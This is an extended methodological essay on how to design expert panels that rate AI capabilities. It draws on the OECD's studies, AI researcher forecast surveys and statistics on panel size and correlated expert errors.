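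None of these datasets contains experts grading professional work, which costs far more than labelling a comment. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of an expert's first review of a GDPval task at $86. At that price, having 120 people grade a single output would cost over $10,000. Most organisers of expert panels want a win rate or a pass rate, and for that, grading new items is usually a better use of money than grading the same items again. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings, finding that grading a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than grading half as many twice. But if each item is graded only once, the organiser can't measure agreement. Dekoninck and colleagues used a second grader for a tenth of the items, which is a sensible compromise.

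### When one expert is enough

In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), the consultant Hamel Husain advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert, a "benevolent dictator", to have the last word on quality. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Colleagues can give their views, but the company doesn't have to settle arguments between graders before improving the product. If a company seems to need five experts to judge one conversation, Husain suspects that its product's scope is too broad. He adds that organisations working across several fields or cultures may need more graders, and should then measure how well those graders agree.

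This is good advice for a company that sets its own standard and wants to know whether this week's version is better than last week's. A strict expert will be strict with both versions, so the comparison is still fair. The HealthBench results also suggest that choosing one physician over another would usually change the overall pass rate by only a few points.

One expert's ratings are a poor basis for claims about what professionals in general would accept. In mental health, the field of Husain's first example, a single expert's ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.269. If the strict Thai examiner had marked alone, answers that two colleagues considered good would have received 1 or 2 points, and nobody would have known that the marking rules were unclear.

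An expert can check their own consistency by regrading some old outputs without looking at the earlier marks, but the company needs a second expert to discover the first one's blind spots. If the second expert independently grades 100 outputs, the company can estimate an agreement rate of around 80% to within about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the 90% agreement among the proof judges from the 71% among GDPval's graders.

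## Wording the question so that experts judge the same thing

Experts who rate or forecast AI capabilities have to make assumptions about whatever the question leaves out, and some of the disagreement in the OECD's panels arose because experts made different assumptions. Surveys of AI researchers show that changing a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades.

### A narrow system or a general one

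The 11 computer scientists discussed two disputed items in detail at their meeting in December 2021. One was the literacy item in which test-takers have to pick out two countries from a pair of bar charts.

The panel split evenly on this item. The experts who said Yes thought that training on similar charts would fit within the imagined year and budget. According to the OECD, those who said No argued that no general system could yet answer arithmetic questions in ordinary language and also handle graphs, images and other formats. They thought building one would take breakthroughs far beyond that budget.

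The salesperson's mileage log led to the same argument. Experts who gave high ratings thought a team could adapt an existing question-answering system to such tables if it had enough examples. Others accepted that this might work for the single item but gave low ratings because they thought the same system also had to solve the rest of the numeracy test.

These experts disagreed less about AI than their ratings suggest. On literacy, they generally agreed that systems trained on enough similar questions could solve most of the items one at a time. They also agreed that no AI could yet handle the whole test as well as a high-performing person. If the OECD had asked about these separately, it would probably have received mostly Yes to the first and mostly No to the second. Instead, it asked a single question, and experts' answers depended partly on which of the two they had in mind.

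The OECD had told the experts to imagine one system for all the literacy items and another for all the numeracy items. Some experts judged each item separately anyway, perhaps because AI researchers are used to building systems for narrowly defined problems. Experts were more tempted to do this on the numeracy test because its maps, tables and pictures look like unrelated tasks.

Whether experts had a narrow or a general system in mind also affected what they thought an item required. Some argued that AI could answer certain literacy items by "shallow" processing, or finding a passage that resembles the wording of the question. Others, who were considering the whole test and similar tasks outside it, thought a system would need "deep" processing, or interpreting what the text means, and they rated the same items lower.

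But part of the dispute was about AI itself. The optimists thought a budget of more than ten million dollars would be enough to build a system that mastered the literacy test. The pessimists said such a system needed major advances in language processing, so money wasn't the main obstacle. Clearer wording wouldn't have settled their argument, because both sides were now talking about the whole test.

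### Other gaps in the question

The limits of one year and one million dollars came from the 2016 pilot, whose participants needed a way to rate current AI on a test that nobody had built a system for. By 2021 some experts thought the sum was unrealistically small by the standards of commercial AI projects.

For the occupational tasks of July 2022, the OECD allowed any amount of development, as long as the hypothetical team used established techniques. This removed the argument about money but raised the question of whether a very expensive system counts. Kalamova reports that experts said a specialised system might do a task well but cost too much compared with human labour.

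The word "current" was also open to interpretation. The OECD defined current techniques as those covered well enough in the research literature for people to describe what they can and can't do, but experts still had to decide whether a technique published the previous month qualified. For the school science test, according to Baret and colleagues, the OECD added that the imagined project should apply existing techniques, not research new ones. That is clearer, but it wouldn't have resolved the bar-chart dispute, in which experts disagreed about whether existing techniques were enough or more research was needed.

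The year of preparation made "current" even harder to define. In the nine months between the two numeracy assessments, researchers released several language models adapted to mathematical problems, including Google's Minerva. An expert in December 2021 had to decide whether the imagined team could use methods that others published while it was working.

A rating of "Maybe" could mean several things. Some experts used it for a hesitant Yes, which is why the OECD counted it as half a Yes in some of its calculations. An expert who took the 50% literally could mean that a system would get such an item right about half the time. Another expert could give the same answer because they thought a system would either always succeed or always fail, but didn't know which.

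Even the way a test-taker enters an answer mattered. People answer some items by clicking an option and others by typing or highlighting text. Experts said computers might have considerable difficulty with some of these formats, such as clicking. An expert who took this into account would give a lower rating for a reason unrelated to reading or arithmetic. In the occupational study, the OECD avoided the problem by telling experts to think of the final result and to assume that the materials could be converted into a form convenient for AI.

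Short task descriptions may make a job look easier than it is. Most of the occupational tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. For example, experts rated the manicure, which had a shorter description, above the chemical wave. Kalamova warns that the tasks with shorter descriptions may have been easier, and a manicure probably does pose fewer safety problems than treating hair on somebody's head. An organiser could test whether length affects ratings by giving a random half of the experts a short description of a task and the other half a long description of the same task.

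### How far the OECD's repairs worked

The OECD revised its instructions several times between 2016 and 2022.

| Study | Development that experts could assume | How the OECD explained the task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult tests, 2016 | Current techniques, one year, $1 million | Test materials in advance and a two-day meeting |
| Adult tests, December 2021 | The same | Test materials a week in advance; one system for each test |
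| School science, June 2022 | Existing techniques, no new research | Framework document, ten sample items; experts describe one system |
| Occupational tasks, July 2022 | Established techniques, any amount of work | Task descriptions of varying length, with lists of subtasks |
| Adult numeracy, September 2022 | Current techniques, one year | Framework document, nine sample items; experts describe one system |

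The framework document explained which human skill the test measures, how it does so, what makes an item difficult and how examiners score it. The sample items showed the range of formats and difficulty. Baret and colleagues compare them to training data, from which an expert can picture the machine-learning system a team might build. The experts also advised the OECD to replace the million dollars with a budget typical of a major commercial AI project.

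The request to describe a system came out of the 2021 meeting, where experts with different ratings turned out to be imagining different machines. One optimist proposed a set of specialised systems, each trained on one type of question, with a program to send each question to the right system. This was feasible at the time, but small changes in the tasks could have made it fail. An expert with ratings near the middle suggested combining separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some experts with low ratings imagined a single system that learns many types of task from text and images together, an approach that was still under development.

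These descriptions are useful even if they don't bring the experts closer together, because the organiser can use them to tell whether two experts who give ratings of 20% and 80% disagree about AI or are imagining different systems. If the experts describe different systems, the wording needs more work.

The four specialists in mathematical reasoning tested the revised instructions in September 2022. They said the description was clear, and the variety of items no longer gave them trouble. Their ratings still varied widely, with one expert mostly negative, one mostly positive and two in between. This time they differed over whether to count the progress they expected during the year of preparation.

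Since all four expected AI to solve the test soon, the OECD concluded that they agreed in substance and that its instructions should allow less time for development. But people can agree that something will happen "soon" and still have quite different views of how likely it is, which only numerical estimates would show.

The September study can't show how much the new wording helped, because the OECD changed the experts and the instructions at the same time. The overall result hardly changed, but at the second-lowest level of difficulty, where the groups' results can be compared most precisely, the original 11 experts' figure was 12 percentage points higher than the specialists'. The OECD would have had to randomly assign similar experts to the old or new instructions to measure the effect of the wording alone.

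The meetings also took place after the experts had submitted their ratings. Baret and colleagues report that experts often said in these meetings how they would change a rating now that they understood the task better, but nobody reopened the survey, so the recorded ratings still reflected their earlier understanding. An organiser can avoid this by having the experts discuss the question before anyone rates, or by collecting final ratings before the meeting ends.

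More detailed instructions can also create new confusion. In 2021 the OECD rejected a proposal to have experts list the abilities each item requires and then rate AI on each one, because the experts would have had to agree on the list. In September 2022 it tried a version of this idea with nine of the occupational tasks. The experts received videos and better job descriptions, and rated AI on a selection of 18 abilities from a McKinsey framework, each with three levels.

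Many experts found the categories vague and didn't know what "human-level" meant on the scale. They were unsure whether to rate AI's ability in general or only the ability the task required. Some asked whether the robot they were to imagine would work alone or assist a person.

There is also a limit to how much experts will read. The adult tests already contain 113 items, and a long introduction adds to the work. It is usually better to specify only the few points that change an expert's answer.

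### How wording moves forecasts

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and gave random groups different versions of some questions. Because the groups were random, a large difference between their answers is unlikely to come from who was in them.

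One group estimated when machines working without human help would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines would be able to do this for every *occupation*. Both groups had to consider whether automation would be possible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a probability curve and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the average reached 50%.

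| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 dates are calculated from the 45 and 122 years given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024 but came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its figures.

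The difference is smaller than it was, but the date for occupations is still later than the date for tasks, which is surprising. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast for occupations is so much later than the one for tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks came with the assumption that no major disruption would hold back science. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also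 have associated occupations with physical work, or have estimated when employers would adopt AI despite the instruction not to. If so, they departed from their instructions, as some of the OECD's experts did when told to imagine a single system.

The form of the answer matters too. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within set periods, typically 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed years). Both forms describe the same kind of curve, so a consistent person should give matching answers. For the question about every task, the chance reached 50% at 17 years with fixed probabilities and at 34 years with fixed years.

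Counted from 2023, the two forms of the question give dates of 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, which produced the headline date of 2047. The two forms differ by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the headline date had moved since the 2022 survey. Both surveys used the same mix of questions, so wording doesn't explain that move. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates, at 34 years away, was sooner than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years.

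Keeping the wording constant makes trends more reliable, but smaller trends can still depend on the form of the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers that 49 researchers gave in 2016 and again in 2019. Their combined date appeared to move from 2062 to 2076. When researchers were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the change was statistically significant (p = 0.03), meaning that so large a difference would be unusual if opinions hadn't changed. When they were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, there was no sign of a change (p = 0.86).

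Organisers can also misread the answers to their own question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a three-year survey that collects forecasts from AI experts and other groups. One question asked panel members to predict how others would later judge which of several scenarios had come true. The organisers reported the answers as probabilities, including a 28% chance of slow progress. But an expert might answer 28% because they are sure that 28% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and that most will choose a different one. That answer is a predicted share of votes, and the expert could see almost no chance of slow progress winning the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after criticism on a discussion forum where the organisers had posted the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

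One of the critical posts, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), also describes a more extreme case from a survey the institute published in 2023. When respondents gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When respondents gave it as "1 in X" and were shown examples of other events with their odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

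Some changes of wording have less effect. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each of four versions of a question about extinction and similar catastrophes gave a median of 5% or 10% in the 2023 survey. It is hard to predict which changes will matter, so an organiser with enough respondents should try at least two versions on randomly assigned groups within the panel.

### A model question

The following wording would suit a panel that rates current AI on a test like the OECD's numeracy test.

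> The attached document describes the test and gives ten sample items that cover all its formats. Of the AI systems that the public could use on 1 December 2026, name the one you think would do best on the whole test, and judge that system on every item. Nobody may retrain or modify the system for this test. It receives the text and images that a human test-taker sees, with a short written instruction, and works without human help. It may write its answer where a person would have to click. Ignore the cost of using it. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this system would answer the item below correctly at its first attempt? If you don't know enough to judge, choose "Don't know". Please give the main evidence for your answer.

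This wording drops the imagined development project, which caused much of the trouble in the OECD's studies. A panel on reading or arithmetic no longer needs that project, because today's general AI systems accept text and images without special preparation. Experts may still name different systems, but the organiser will know which ones and can test them.

For some tasks, such as those involving robots, a team would have to adapt a system first. A useful definition for these cases, from Grace and colleagues, is that a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. An organiser who wants a rating of current AI should add that the laboratory may use only techniques published before a stated date.

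Before sending out a question, the organiser can ask three or four experts to explain in their own words what they would be judging. If they describe different things, one of the points in this checklist probably needs attention.

| Point to settle | What the organiser should state |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Whether one system must do all the items or a different system may do each |
| Date | The day by which the system must exist, and whether a published description is enough |
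| Development | How much time, money and new research experts may assume |
| Materials and answers | What the system receives, and in what form it may respond |
| Setting | Where the work takes place and with which objects, in similar detail for every task |
| Human help | Whether the system works alone or assists somebody |
| Success | The required quality and number of attempts, and which people serve as the comparison, if any |
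| Cost and adoption | Whether AI must be cheaper than a person, or actually in use |
| Meaning of the answer | What the numbers stand for, and when to choose "Don't know" |
| Forecasts only | Whether experts give years or probabilities, and how somebody will decide if the event has happened |

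## Choosing experts by specialism and by knowledge of recent methods

Two experts who understand a question the same way can still give different ratings because they know different AI test results, as Baret and colleagues observed in the OECD's panels.

Suppose an item requires a system to read a chart and answer a question about it in words, and that current systems understand such questions 90% of the time and read such charts correctly 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the systems will get 72% of these items right. A language researcher who last looked at chart reading two years ago may estimate the language figure correctly but put chart reading at 40%, and will then expect a success rate of 36%, which is 36 points too low.

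Experts with outdated knowledge usually rate AI too low, because AI systems tend to improve. But they can also rate it too high if they have missed a negative finding, such as a study in which a well-known system fails when the questions are reworded.

Many items in the OECD's tests need several subfields at once, so Baret and colleagues rejected the option of sending the charts to vision researchers and the texts to language researchers. A panel therefore needs good *subfield coverage*, meaning that it includes specialists for every kind of item it must judge. A *specialist* here is an expert whose own research subfield is the one an item tests.

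### Four specialists in mathematical reasoning

After the 11 computer scientists split over numeracy in December 2021, the OECD looked for people who knew more about the subject. It chose four researchers because they had published on mathematical reasoning by AI or taken part in conferences on it. They rated the same 56 items in September 2022. One of them, Daniel Hendrycks, was the first author of the paper that introduced MATH, then the leading benchmark in the field.

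The specialists found the items easier to rate than the first group had, which the OECD attributes to their better understanding of the field. But the two groups' results were similar. The specialists' figure was 12 points lower at Level 2, a difference of only two or three of the 21 items at that level, and somewhat higher at the other levels.

The OECD concluded that neither the new instructions nor the change of expertise had much effect on group ratings. That doesn't follow, because the effects of the new instructions, the new experts and the later date may have cancelled out. For example, nine months of new research could have raised the ratings by 15 points while the request to describe one system for the whole test lowered them by 15. Specialist knowledge could also have pushed the ratings in either direction.

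Four people are also too few to represent a field. If the mostly negative expert says No to an item and the mostly positive one says Yes, the other two experts decide the result. If both say Yes, the item counts as solvable, three votes to one. If they disagree, the vote is tied and the OECD leaves the item out. The specialists' verdict on many items may therefore have depended on two people.

Even the description of the four experts is uncertain, because an OECD report describes one of them as mostly positive and another report describes the same expert as mostly negative. The first description fits better with the rest of the account, in which three of the four gave middle to high ratings.

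The September round also added little expertise in computer vision, where Baret and colleagues suspected a blind spot. The OECD lists some form of language processing as a field for seven of the original 11 experts and computer vision for two. Among the four specialists, it lists language processing for three and vision for none. These short descriptions may be incomplete, but the OECD chose the four for their knowledge of mathematics, and much of the difficulty lay in the charts, maps and pictures.

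The round shows that specialists can disagree widely about their own subject. Knowing more about mathematical reasoning wouldn't have settled their dispute over the year of preparation, because the answer depended on what the OECD wanted.

### Robotics experts and other AI researchers

The occupational study of July 2022 allows a cleaner comparison, because all 12 experts rated the same 13 tasks at the same time with the same instructions. Four were experts in robotics, while the other eight knew more about AI without a body, such as language systems. Kalamova reports that the robotics experts were more confident on average that AI and robots could do the tasks.

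They might have known about robots that the others hadn't heard of, or they might have been more optimistic in general. The experts' answers about the steps within each task help to distinguish these explanations. Some steps were physical, such as assembling parts, and others required reasoning or language, such as documenting the work. The following invented figures show the answers we would expect under each explanation.

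| Explanation | Who rated | Physical steps AI can do | Reasoning and language steps AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special knowledge | Robotics experts | 60% | 70% |
| Special knowledge | Other experts | 40% | 70% |
| General optimism | Robotics experts | 60% | 90% |
| General optimism | Other experts | 40% | 70% |

The actual results suggest general optimism more than special knowledge. The robotics experts often gave slightly higher ratings for both kinds of step. They were also confident that machines could handle much of the physical work in metalworking and product design, which fits special knowledge better. The two groups agreed on other manual work. Both doubted that a robot could do the nursing task or give a client a chemical wave, but thought the physical side of a manicure was feasible.

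Two experts could account for much of the difference between the groups' overall averages. The highest average, 73%, came from Guillaume Avrin, a robotics expert, and the lowest, 30%, came from José Hernández-Orallo, who works on measuring AI and was in the other group. The other ten were all near the middle. If each of them had averaged exactly 50%, the robotics group would still have been about 8 points ahead. Even if specialism had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance (4/12 × 8/11) that the highest rater was a robotics expert and the lowest was not. Kalamova rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups.

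A larger study could use the same comparison. An organiser can't assign people at random to be robotics experts, but can ask everyone to rate items inside and outside each specialism. If specialists differ from their colleagues only on items in their own specialism, knowledge is the more likely reason. The comparison still wouldn't show which group was right.

### Knowing the field, the newest systems and the job

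"Expertise" in these studies covers at least three kinds of knowledge. An expert may know an AI subfield, including its methods and typical failures. They may know what the newest systems can do, from using them or reading recent results. Or they may know the job the panel is judging. A professor of computer vision may know the subfield well but not know what the newest systems can do. A dental assistant who uses a chatbot every day may know both the newest systems and the job without knowing any AI subfield.

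The OECD's occupational panel mostly lacked knowledge of the jobs, so some members looked up the work online. The robotics experts knew what robots could do but not exactly what a metalworker or cosmetologist has to do, so they couldn't match robots' abilities to the tasks. Some of the other experts didn't know the latest methods of robot control. Even people in the field had difficulty keeping up, because robots capable of complex manipulation were hard for researchers to obtain.

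*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a well-known study of AI and employment, had a similar gap. It estimated how many work tasks in the United States were "exposed" to language models, meaning that a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed output from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for OpenAI. They knew language models well, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't come from a wide range of occupations and may have misjudged how reliable AI would be in unfamiliar ones.

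The raters mostly judged general activities, usually without knowing which occupations these belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing customers' cheques in person and an online merchant e-mailing confirmations. A language model could plausibly write the e-mails but can't hand over the cash, and a rater who sees only the general description has to give both jobs the same label. Where labels differed significantly, Eloundou and colleagues collected new ones for the task and occupation together.

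The later version of the study, published in *Science*, adds that the raters had a limited understanding of workflows and of the software used in particular occupations (page shown in Autor and Thompson's 2024 lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*). This matters because one category of exposure covered tasks that would need extra software around the language model. To judge whether such software would halve the time a task takes, a rater should know which programs people in the job already use.

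Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tasks, and its labels matched the human ones 65.6% of the time when all the exposure categories were counted. This agreement can't replace knowledge of the job, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its labels closer to the human ones, so it may repeat the raters' mistakes.

One solution is to ask AI experts and workers different questions. Shao and colleagues asked AI experts what current AI could do, because workers who know their jobs well may have seen little of it. They asked 1,500 workers what they wanted AI to do. The workers saw only tasks from their own occupation and had to confirm that they were familiar with a task before rating it.

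Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, go further by not asking anyone to judge AI. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each of 18 mental capabilities, such as working memory, is for their work. They measured the same capabilities in six AI systems using benchmark items that an AI model had labelled by difficulty, following rules written by experts. They then combined the two sets of results into a score for how well a system suits a task.

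They argue that workers are well placed to say what their job requires but may be poor at predicting what an AI system will do. Job requirements also change more slowly than AI does, so workers' answers stay useful when a new model comes out, while an expert's rating of AI may become outdated.

This division of labour is sensible, and it avoids some of the confusion of September 2022, when the OECD asked computer scientists to rate both AI's abilities and the requirements of the job. But the employees say only how much each capability matters, not how much of it the task needs, so a system can score well and still fall short of the minimum. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to try out, not to replace trials.

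### Does familiarity with AI change ratings?

Ideally, a study would have AI experts rate the same tasks at the same time, and would record how recently each has done research, which systems they use and who employs them. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here does this, so they offer only indirect evidence, much of it from people who aren't AI experts.

Teachers and other education practitioners who know more about AI tend to think it can do more. *Practitioner Beliefs and Behaviors in AI-Enhanced Education* (2026) found a correlation of 0.33 (p = 0.005) between familiarity with AI and belief in its functional capabilities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Judging by these figures, the sample was only about 70 people. Familiarity had almost no relationship with views on oversight of AI (0.06), so respondents who knew more about AI weren't simply more enthusiastic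 about every statement.

Seven people in this survey said they were familiar with AI but didn't use it, and they had the lowest average belief in its capabilities of any group. Maybe people have to use AI to appreciate what it can do, or maybe people who think little of it see no reason to use it. Seven respondents in a single survey are too few to show which explanation is right.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of the general public, has the same problem. Participants who used AI more had higher opinions of its capabilities, and most non-users had negative opinions, though only 6.5% of participants were non-users. Users were also much more likely to report a good experience with AI. This could be because they know more about it or because people who have bad experiences stop using it.

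An expert's employer may matter too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 experts about whether AI could take over AI research. Those at the leading AI companies regularly discussed scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development, while the academics were consistently sceptical. The study suggests that company researchers may be influenced by their closeness to the most advanced systems, but also by a workplace culture that encourages such discussions. The interviews were about the future of AI research, so they don't show that the two groups would rate current AI differently on a given task.

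An organiser can't tell from seniority whether an expert has used a new AI system, so it is better to ask. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) covered 760 scientists who write computer programs. Those with more years of programming experience used generative AI slightly less often (a correlation of −0.12), and student research assistants used it most. Years of experience accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in use.

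Researchers can assign familiarity with a new system at random, which they can't do with specialism. They could have a random half of a panel use a current system for an hour before rating and give the other half the usual materials. A difference between the halves' ratings would then show the effect of that hour, at least for that system and those tasks. This would cost little compared with recruiting another panel.

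Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to believe that out-of-date knowledge lowers ratings, but we won't know by how much. The effect probably also depends on the subject. Specialists are likely to add the most in areas with little research, such as everyday numeracy in 2021, where a good general knowledge of AI doesn't include the relevant results.

### Should specialists judge their own field?

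Specialists may have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do, because success in their field can bring them research money, and those who work for AI companies may gain financially when people believe in the products. Specialists may also rate AI too low, because they regularly see systems fail in ways that outsiders don't see.

The OECD's results don't show a consistent bias in either direction. The mathematics specialists were more negative than the first group at one level of difficulty and more positive at the others. The robotics experts were more confident overall, but they were as doubtful as everyone else about nursing and hairdressing. Each group had only four people, so a real bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

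People who know the job can also have a stake. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, warns that workers may overestimate or underestimate how far AI can automate their tasks because they fear for their jobs or know little about AI. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% (about 13% of all the workers) mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23% (about 6% of all the workers) mentioned losing their jobs. Workers' low opinion of AI therefore can't be dismissed as fear of unemployment.

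Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would remove many of the people who know most. Panels already struggle to recruit experts from industry. Baret and colleagues found that business secrecy often made these experts uncomfortable about taking part, and that panels might need to offer larger payments to attract them. Without them, there may be fewer conflicts of interest, but the people on the panel may also know less about the newest systems.

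It is better to include specialists and make them show their evidence. If a robotics expert says that a machine can assemble a part, the organiser can ask which machine did it and where. Other members can then check whether it worked outside a laboratory. The organiser should also question a specialist who says no, because the failure they remember may come from a system that is now two years old. A non-specialist who has never heard of the machine can't offer anything to check. A panel should also have specialists from more than one employer, because they are less likely to share the same interests and gaps in knowledge.

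Specialists also need to share their knowledge with the other members before the panel submits its ratings. In 2021 the OECD gave its experts a mailing list during the rating period, and several used it to ask questions or make comments. But the experts shared most research references at the meeting, after everyone had submitted their ratings. An organiser could ask each specialist for the best recent success and the worst recent failure in their subfield, and send these to the whole panel before rating begins.

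### What to ask about each item

An organiser has to ask experts what they know about each item, because it can't be worked out from their job titles. Factual questions work better than asking experts to rate their own expertise from 1 to 5, because a confident person will give themselves a higher rating than a modest person with the same knowledge.

| What to find out | Question for the expert | Possible answers |
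|---|---|---|
| AI subfield | Which of the abilities needed here have you researched in the past two years? | Language, vision, mathematics, robot control, another, none |
| Newest systems | When did you last see an AI system try something like this, and which system was it? | Month and name of system, or "never" |
| Source of the rating | What is your rating mainly based on? | My own test, a published result, a colleague's account, a general impression |
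| The job | How do you know this work? | I have done it, watched it, read about it, or don't know it |
| Stake | Would you or your employer gain if people believed that AI could, or couldn't, do this? | Yes or No, with a short explanation |

For 13 occupational tasks, an organiser can ask each expert the first four questions about every task, which takes 52 short answers. The same questions about 56 numeracy items would take 224 answers, and many experts would stop reading. The organiser can instead sort the items into five types (plain text, tables, charts, maps and pictures), ask the four questions about each type, and let experts add a note about any item that differs. This takes 20 answers and still records familiarity with every item. Most experts will need to answer the question about their stake only once.

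Experts should answer these questions before they rate, so that they aren't tempted to overstate their knowledge to justify a bold rating. The organiser can then compare the ratings of experts who have recently seen a system try an item with the ratings of those who haven't. If the first group gives higher ratings on charts but not on plain text, the others may have missed something about charts, and the organiser can ask for the evidence. In a panel of ten, such a difference is a reason to look more closely, but not to discard anyone's ratings.

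If the answers show that nobody on the panel has seen a system try a certain kind of item in the past six months, the organiser can run a few examples on a current system and send everyone the results before the rating begins.

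## How many experts to ask

A larger panel's average depends less on which individuals happened to accept the invitation, and the panel is more likely to include somebody who knows the relevant research. But adding experts doesn't correct a mistake that most of the field makes.

### How precise an average is

Suppose an organiser picks *n* experts at random from a large field, and the experts answer without influencing one another. Three steps give the precision of the panel's average, where SD is the standard deviation of answers across the field.

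1. The variance of one answer is SD². Variances of independent answers add up, so the sum of all the answers has a variance of n × SD².
2. The average is that sum divided by n. Dividing a number by n divides its variance by n², which leaves SD² / n.
3. The square root of this variance is the *standard error*:

standard error = SD / √n

The standard error is the typical distance between the panel's average answer and the whole field's average answer. In about 95% of panels, that distance is less than twice the standard error.

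In the OECD's numeracy panel of December 2021, the 11 experts' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the standard error was 35 / √11, or 10.6 points. A second panel of 11 from the same field would typically have differed from the first by about 15 points. To cut the standard error to 5 points, the OECD would have needed (35 / 5)², or 49 experts. On the literacy test, where the standard deviation was about 15, nine would have been enough.

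| Number of experts | Standard error if SD is 15 | Standard error if SD is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 10.6 |
| 33 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 49 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many experts. If no earlier study gives a standard deviation, the organiser can assume 50, the highest possible on a scale from 0 to 100. This maximum occurs when half the field answers 0 and the other half answers 100. A standard error of 5 would then take 100 experts.

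These numbers are for an average over a whole test, and a reliable majority verdict on a single disputed item needs more people. If 60% of a field would say Yes to an item, a random panel of 11 has a Yes majority only about 75% of the time. This rises to about 88% with 33 experts and about 98% with 101.

### Errors that experts share

The standard error measures how well a panel represents its field, not how close the field is to the truth. To account for errors that experts share, let SD now stand for the typical size of an expert's error, meaning the distance between their answer and the truth, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between two experts' errors. A ρ of 0 means that one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and a ρ of 1 means that they all make the same errors.

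The variance of the summed errors now includes a term for each expert paired with each of the others:

variance of the sum = n × SD² + n(n − 1) × ρ × SD²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = SD² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A panel of *m* fully independent experts would have a variance of SD² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective panel size*, the number of independent experts whose average would be as precise as the actual panel's:

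effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 33 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

As a panel grows, its effective size approaches a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between experts. At a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than about 3.3.

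In 1978, Hogarth published a version of this result that gives the correlation between a panel's average and the truth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, started from the experts' errors and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, point out that the two formulas are essentially equivalent, although Hogarth's uses the correlation between experts' answers rather than between their errors.

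In Hogarth's version, the correlation between experts matters as much as their individual accuracy. Suppose five experts each give answers that correlate 0.6 with the truth and 0.7 with the other experts' answers. Their average then correlates 0.69 with the truth. If their answers correlated only 0.4 with one another, that figure would be 0.83. To gain as much by choosing more accurate experts, the organiser would need people whose answers each correlate 0.73 with the truth. A new member who draws on different evidence can therefore improve the average more than a slightly more accurate one who reads the same papers as the others.

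In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, experts' answers correlate mainly because the available information overlaps. If the pieces of evidence all point the same way, experts who weigh them differently still reach similar answers. AI experts who follow the same benchmarks are in this position. The correlation is also lower when experts are less reliable, because their random mistakes differ, so a low correlation is not a good sign in itself.

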